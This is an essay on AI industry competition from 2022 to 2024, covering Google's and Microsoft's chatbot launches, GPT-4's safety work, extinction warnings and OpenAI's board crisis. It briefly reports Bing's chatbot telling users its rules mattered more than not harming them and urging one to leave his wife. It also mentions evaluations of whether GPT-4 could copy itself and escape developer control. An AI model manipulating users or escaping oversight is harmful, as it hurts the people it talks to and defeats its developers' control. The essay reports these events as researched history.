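At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether holding back the company's chatbot LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers, according to a CNBC account republished by Newsio (2022). Dean said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur.

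Google's management was already preparing to move faster. A council of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review plans for new AI products, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that management had declared a "code red" and reassigned staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to help develop and release AI products. (Altman declared a "code red" of his own in December 2025, this time over Google's Gemini, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.)

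The clearest evidence that Google became less cautious is an internal presentation obtained by The New York Times. It described a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Development teams would also find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releasing the technology, according to the version of the article in Khaleej Times. A decision to recalibrate risk just after a competitor's success is hard to explain as an effort to reduce bureaucracy, although the faster reviews alone could be explained that way.

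Google also had a commercial reason for its earlier caution. Advertising made up more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advert. Holding LaMDA back therefore protected Google's income as well as its reputation, until ChatGPT made waiting seem riskier than launching.

### Bing, Bard and a costly mistake

Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. On 7 February it presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the audience that "the race starts today". In an interview with The Verge that day, he said he hoped Google would want to show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

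Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. In Google's advert, Bard's answer to a question wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A European telescope had taken them in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans in Paris. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 8% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

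Investors who sold Google's shares may have been reacting less to Bard's mistake than to the prospect of Google losing its hold on search. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's financial results, but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably when an outside researcher pointed them out. If so, the fall in Google's shares was not the kind of penalty for carelessness that Askell and colleagues hoped would keep companies safe, and it gave Google a reason to move faster. Staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting on 2 March, after what Mollman (2023) described as a "demoralizing" demonstration.

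Bing's chatbot soon had more serious problems. Microsoft had opened it to a limited group of testers, and some of them received hostile or bizarre replies in long conversations. The chatbot insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published some of its hidden instructions, that its rules were "more important than not harming you". During a conversation that lasted about two hours, it professed love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot could not carry out its threats, but these conversations showed that Microsoft could not reliably predict how its product would behave.

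Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or push it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It raised these limits to six and 60 within days and relaxed them further later. The episode offers some support for iterative deployment, since public testing exposed the fault and Microsoft responded quickly. But users had to encounter the behaviour first, and shortening conversations did not remove its cause.

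In March the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft reduced it to about seven in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and laid off the rest during a company-wide round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it was still investing in the area.

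ChatGPT's success therefore cannot explain the larger cut, but pressure to release OpenAI's models might. Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told the team about the reorganisation. He said that pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get those models to customers was "very, very high". In an internal email that The New York Times reported in April, Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems the company could fix later.

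### GPT-4 and the advice to wait

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI quoted its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project, and said this risk was one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. By OpenAI's figures, this work made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

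OpenAI also recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and method of selling GPT-4 would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. The card does not give the number of forecasters or the size of the effects they expected, and OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental.

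The card does not say that OpenAI took either piece of advice, and the company's actions suggest that it did not. OpenAI released the model at roughly the time it had planned before ChatGPT came out, gave a live online demonstration and named companies already using the model. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so some of the public had already been using the model for five weeks.

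OpenAI partly defended the publicity, writing that recent releases had shown that a quiet launch does little when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. This fits what had happened with ChatGPT. The case for further delay is harder to judge. If the forecasters answered before ChatGPT took off, they may have overestimated what a delay could still achieve by March, when Google and Microsoft were already racing. But a delay would also have allowed more testing. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions it tried were ineffective, but it could not fine-tune them and did not have the final model. It called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

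Competition also affected what OpenAI published. In its GPT-4 technical report, the company withheld details of how it had built the model and its training data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* quotes this passage in assessing the company's transparency. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to share their work. Withholding the details made it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's safety claims, though it may also have made GPT-4 harder to copy.

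### From holding back to shipping

Anthropic began offering Claude to customers on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Six days earlier, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had started releasing Claude once the best publicly available models had come closer to matching it. This reasoning is coherent, because a release does less to speed up a race when the public already has a similar model. It also means that each company's release gives the next company less reason to wait.

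Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list. A week later, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, later called the competition "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

Google and Anthropic had working chatbots before ChatGPT launched, and Microsoft was already pressing to sell OpenAI's models. Some of these products would probably have reached the public in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Its launch made companies willing to take more risk to release them sooner. This was clearest at Google, which had the most to lose from a bad answer and wrote the greater tolerance for risk into its plans.

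## Executives sign the warnings, and their motives are disputed (2023)

In 2023, several of the people selling generative AI became the best-known people warning about its dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about human extinction while their companies were competing to release stronger models. Critics doubted their motives from the start. This matters because the executives' warning is weaker evidence of danger if they stood to gain from being believed.

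### The pause letter and Musk's new company

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every important developer, and the letter asked governments to impose it if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

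More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his research institute, Mila, announced his participation. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not immediately comment, and no leading company agreed to pause.

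Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter came out. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reported the filing in April. That month the Financial Times reported that he was talking to investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors, according to Fortune's (2023) coverage of the company's public launch in July. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a newcomer without a model could have used the six months to catch up. Musk therefore had a commercial interest in the letter that most of its readers could not have known about. This does not prove that he signed for that reason, since he had helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of what AI might do.

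Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's generative models, had not signed. On 1 May he announced that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. According to DW, he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He told The New York Times, in a remark repeated by WHDH, that he consoled himself for his part in developing the technology with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise. Altman had given Musk much the same argument in 2015 as a reason to start a laboratory.

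### Altman asks for a licence

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, and Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) reproduces the hearing. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Asked where the threshold should lie, Altman said computing power would be easiest to measure, but he preferred to base it on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted the scheme for the much more powerful systems he expected later and did not think the models of the day needed it.

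Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who also testified, doubted that a new agency was needed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and suggested letting injured people sue instead.

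The senators had more difficulty getting Altman to describe the danger. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's published 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman discussed jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, then told the committee that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied, again without mentioning extinction, that the industry could do significant harm to the world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

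Hawley also asked about the pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length and wanted audits and safety standards instead. Senator Cory Booker thought the question was moot: "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

### One sentence about extinction

Two weeks later, on 30 May, Altman signed an explicit warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, an American nonprofit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most serious concerns and to show how many experts shared them.

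Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed too, as did executives at Microsoft, but no leader of Meta did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors who study pandemics and climate change.

The sentence contains no estimate of how likely extinction is and no demands on companies. An executive could therefore sign it without promising to change anything, whereas signing the pause letter would have meant endorsing a halt to their company's most important work.

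### OpenAI in Brussels

In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents about OpenAI's dealings with European officials. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which places its heaviest duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI had argued in a September 2022 white paper that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.

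The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave developers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter obligations on such developers, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

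The white paper predates ChatGPT and came eight months before Altman's testimony, so it does not show that OpenAI made opposite requests in Washington and Brussels at the same time. Altman's remarks in May 2023 come closer to showing this. He told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. This does not flatly contradict his support for licensing, because the Act covered existing products and his licensing scheme was for future ones. But he was most enthusiastic about regulation that did not yet exist and would not have applied to anything OpenAI sold.

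### Voluntary promises and the Bletchley summit

Governments responded mainly with voluntary agreements. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have outside experts test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The commitments set no specific penalty for companies that broke them.

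President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further by requiring developers of the largest new models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two days after the order, Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed, again voluntarily, to let governments test new models before release. Britain also asked Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the summit's focus on existential threats.

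### Sincere belief

People who take the executives at their word credit them with believing that advanced AI could kill everyone and that someone will build it whatever any one company does. In this view, the result will be better if a careful company leads, and a company needs large revenues to stay in the lead. A person who believes all of this has a reason both to build the technology and to warn about it, so doing both is not in itself hypocritical.

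The warnings began before there were products to promote, as one would expect if the belief is sincere. Altman published his line about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, and OpenAI's founders worried about the dangers of a race long before they sold anything. But only three months later, Altman wrote to Musk about building a rival to Google's AI effort. Concern about AI then helped OpenAI attract donors and researchers, so even some of the early warnings served its interests.

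Warnings from people without a commercial interest are better evidence of sincere concern. Hellman and the pandemic researchers had no AI company to promote, and Hinton had given up a job at one. Their signatures show that well-informed people can fear extinction without a commercial reason, but not that any particular executive does. The independent and commercial groups also overlapped somewhat, since by July Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was advising Musk's company.

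The history of other industries also gives some reason to think the executives were sincere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. AI executives who talk about extinction are unusual in this respect. Marcus, who distrusted the companies and was sitting next to Altman, told senators that Altman's sincerity was "very apparent physically". A person's manner is poor evidence of what he believes, but Marcus had no obvious reason to flatter Altman.

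The companies' speed is harder to reconcile with the warnings. The belief that a careful company should lead justifies moving fast only if that company stays careful while doing so. If every laboratory sincerely believes it is the responsible one, each will be more averse to losing, and together they can produce the kind of race that the 2013 model describes.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture would give executives a financial reason to ask for strict rules. Warnings make regulation more likely, and compliance usually burdens small firms more. For example, a licence costing $20 million a year would take 2% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in revenue and 40% from one with $50 million. Leading firms may gain more from the loss of competitors than they spend on compliance, and on this account their executives give the warnings to get the rules.

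In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting to capture regulation of the industry. Meta had its own stake in the argument, because a licensing system could have stopped it from giving away the weights of its models. Altman's testimony offers some support for the accusation. When Booker asked about the dangers of having only a few companies at the frontier, Altman answered that there were benefits too, since there would be fewer companies to keep a careful eye on.

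But Altman also told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the other leaders. He warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". This is consistent with the capture theory, because a start-up exempt from licensing would lose the exemption once it became a serious rival. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned at the same hearing that badly designed rules could shut out "the little players". A licence could therefore be a reasonable safety measure and also give OpenAI an advantage.

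OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fits the theory of regulatory capture less well. A company that wanted heavy regulation to hold back its competitors should have welcomed the "high-risk" label, but OpenAI fought it. Defenders of the theory can say that a leading firm supports only the rules it has helped to design. That is plausible, but if asking for rules and resisting them both count as evidence of capture, the theory predicts very little. A preference for light regulation explains OpenAI's behaviour in Europe more simply.

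### Advertising by implying power

Saying that a technology could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors may want a share of it, engineers may want to work on it, and customers may assume that the current version is good. Such warnings can therefore work as marketing if they attract more people than they frighten away. Some researchers suspected OpenAI of this in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI companies, questioned the credibility of people who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. A *Nature* editorial that June argued that doomsday talk encouraged investment.

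Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to AI Index figures cited by Swoboda and colleagues. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the investment and had also raised concern by speeding up development. Google and Microsoft were already committing themselves to competing in AI in the winter before the extinction statement, which supports this explanation.

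Some sellers of AI avoided alarm, which is also odd if alarm helps sell it. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and Gomez complained about the emphasis on doomsday while selling Cohere's models to businesses. Altman had played down ChatGPT soon after its launch, and at the Senate he described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

The danger the executives chose to warn about fits the advertising theory better. Warning about an imagined future system doesn't hurt sales today, whereas admitting that the current product invents facts might. OpenAI did admit this, though, when it launched ChatGPT and again before the Senate. The warnings may well have made the technology seem more impressive, but an executive can benefit from that impression without having intended to create it.

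### Distraction from present harms

Gebru's main charge was that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. As an explanation of executives' motives, the argument assumes three things: attention is limited, so time spent on distant dangers leaves less for present ones; companies prefer to discuss distant dangers because nobody can sue or fine them over an event that has not happened; and executives know this and choose their subjects accordingly.

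Meta's Nick Clegg made a milder version of the complaint, saying that current problems deserved full attention. He also had a product to sell, which suggests that scepticism about extinction is no better evidence of disinterest than alarm about it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, finding apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers. The article criticises wealthy countries for treating extinction as the most important risk when misinformation may harm the global South sooner.

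*Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't determine how much attention the subject deserves.

Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk increases hype, lets executives dominate policy discussions, shifts companies' public statements towards the future, and draws legislators towards technology that does not exist yet. For each of these effects, the researchers asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether present harms lost attention as a result. They found the argument largely unsupported. Biden's executive order, for example, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's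 governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks.

One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Laws about present harms are evidence that legislators did not forget those harms, but they do not show how many more such laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

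The Senate hearing fits especially poorly with the theory that executives warn of extinction to change the subject. Most of the hearing dealt with elections, copyright, privacy and jobs, and Altman said that was appropriate. He avoided discussing extinction even when the chairman gave him a clear opening by reading Altman's own words about it.

### Experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments with preregistered hypotheses between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite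 real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject rather than tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the higher chance of false positives when testing many hypotheses.

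| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. The only sign of distraction in the table is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, but that study was not an exact repeat. Its participants were all American and rated every statement, whereas the second study included British participants and asked each person to rate only one statement of each kind. In every group of the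 third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in online panel, so their average level of worry may not match the public's, though this matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups. A bigger limitation is that they saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens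 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also cannot show what executives intended, since an attempt to distract people might fail.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. It argues that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. If so, warning of extinction was a weak way for executives to frighten voters into demanding regulation, which counts against regulatory capture as their motive, but a good way to keep voters calm. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise people, so they have an interest in which message works, but no obvious interest in the dispute over executives' motives.

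### Sincere and self-interested at once

More than one of the four explanations could apply to the same executive. Musk could have feared AI and also wanted time to catch up with OpenAI. Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. OpenAI later disclosed that he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund. Even without a large financial stake, he had reasons to want his company to lead, including influence and reputation.

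Companies' choices when caution would have hurt their business are better evidence of their motives than signing the extinction statement, which required no sacrifice, or supporting a future licensing agency, which required little. OpenAI turned down more demanding options. It released GPT-4 even though its own forecasters had predicted that waiting would ease the race, rejected the pause, and sought lighter regulatory obligations in Europe. Both a cynic and someone who sincerely believed that the world would be safer with OpenAI in front would have made these choices, because that belief makes pursuing the company's interest seem like a duty. The belief's convenience is a good reason for outsiders to want independent checks, though it does not make the belief false. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude from the public in 2022 is harder to attribute to commercial interest, since it left the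 market open to ChatGPT.

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025), which contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. If he had first proposed licences to keep out rivals, he should have wanted them more by 2025, when OpenAI had more rivals and more money for compliance. A sincere fear of extinction should also have persisted as the models grew stronger, unless he had come to think the danger was smaller or the proposed remedy was worse. Politics may explain the change better than either motive. In 2023 senators from both parties were asking how to regulate AI, but by 2025 the government was more worried about losing to China.

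## OpenAI's board crisis and the safety staff who left (November 2023 to 2024)

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit, rather than investors, final control of the business. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within five days. Over the next year, many employees working on the dangers of future AI left the company. No other AI company's legal structure has been tested so publicly against commercial pressure.

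### The board's power over the business

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that employed the staff, sold the products and took investors' money. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

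By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of the research centre CSET and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it. The three outside members needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority.

The directors also needed accurate information, and most of it came from the executives they supervised. The structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. McCauley described this weakness in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

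### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for directors to do their job. The board gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

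The directors first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. When she tried to bring Altman back, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, which Dario Amodei declined, according to Reuters. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, but by that weekend the board had little to offer such a company.

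Microsoft could not overrule the board, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. The company assured OpenAI's employees that they could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed too, and later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) reported.

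Many of the signatories had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. But the staff also had other reasons to sign. They had received no real explanation for the dismissal, and according to their letter the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of a duty to humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade people who had spent years building the company.

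The directors agreed to Altman's return on 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman about his terms for returning. According to California Insider, these included Nadella's approval of the new directors.

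### Candour, safety and money

OpenAI (2023) announced in December that two of its new directors, Taylor and Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but had moved hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman then regained his seat on the board.

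The people who commissioned the review owed their seats to Altman's return, and OpenAI released only the summary. Still, other evidence supports the review's account of why Altman was removed. Shear said within days that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner testified that directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", Newsday reported. Sutskever had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and much of its material came from Murati. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).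 Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Those who believe that OpenAI put money before safety reply that some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Toner said in 2024 that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. A board needs accurate information to supervise safety, even if every product so far has been harmless.

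Distrust better explains why the board dismissed Altman, while commercial pressure explains much of why the dismissal failed, since Microsoft could hire the entire staff and the staff had a share sale to protect. The board's haste and silence also helped Altman, and a better-prepared board might have kept more employees on its side. Personal wealth did not decide everyone's behaviour. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite having a large holding in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026. The evidence does not show that OpenAI would have been safer under someone else. Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for government regulation.

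### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. People now do this partly by judging a model's answers, but this method will stop working if the model understands things they do not. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

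The team's first major experiment, published that December, used a weak model in place of a human supervisor. Researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Despite these errors, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when trained with the best method. Results were much poorer when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

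Experiments like this need the same chips as commercial products. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything near the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's total had since doubled, the team's share would have been 10% even with the promise fully kept. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team got.

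Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike was far more critical, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and Brockman defended the company's record and said they would accept delays to future releases if safety work required them.

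OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune (2024) described what followed as a "massive exodus" of safety specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI risks had left. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superhuman AI.

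In October OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that OpenAI had grown more focused on products during her time there. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the enormous amount of computing power the work requires, she said it was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Many at OpenAI would disagree, since the superalignment team itself wanted access to the strongest models and far more chips. People who resign are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, so their accounts may not represent the views of OpenAI's other safety researchers. However, several people made the complaint about computing power, and it concerned a specific promise that OpenAI could have shown it had kept.

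### The price of speaking

Departing staff had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked them to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

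Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. He may have signed without reading closely, but the power to take equity was in the documents that set up OpenAI's share scheme as well as in the exit form. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or take their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

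The threat of losing shares could keep employees quiet even if no one actually lost any. Someone with $2 million in shares who thought speaking out carried a 5% chance of losing them would face an expected loss of $100,000, with no personal gain to offset it. Outsiders therefore had reason to wonder how many people who had left earlier would have said more without the threat.

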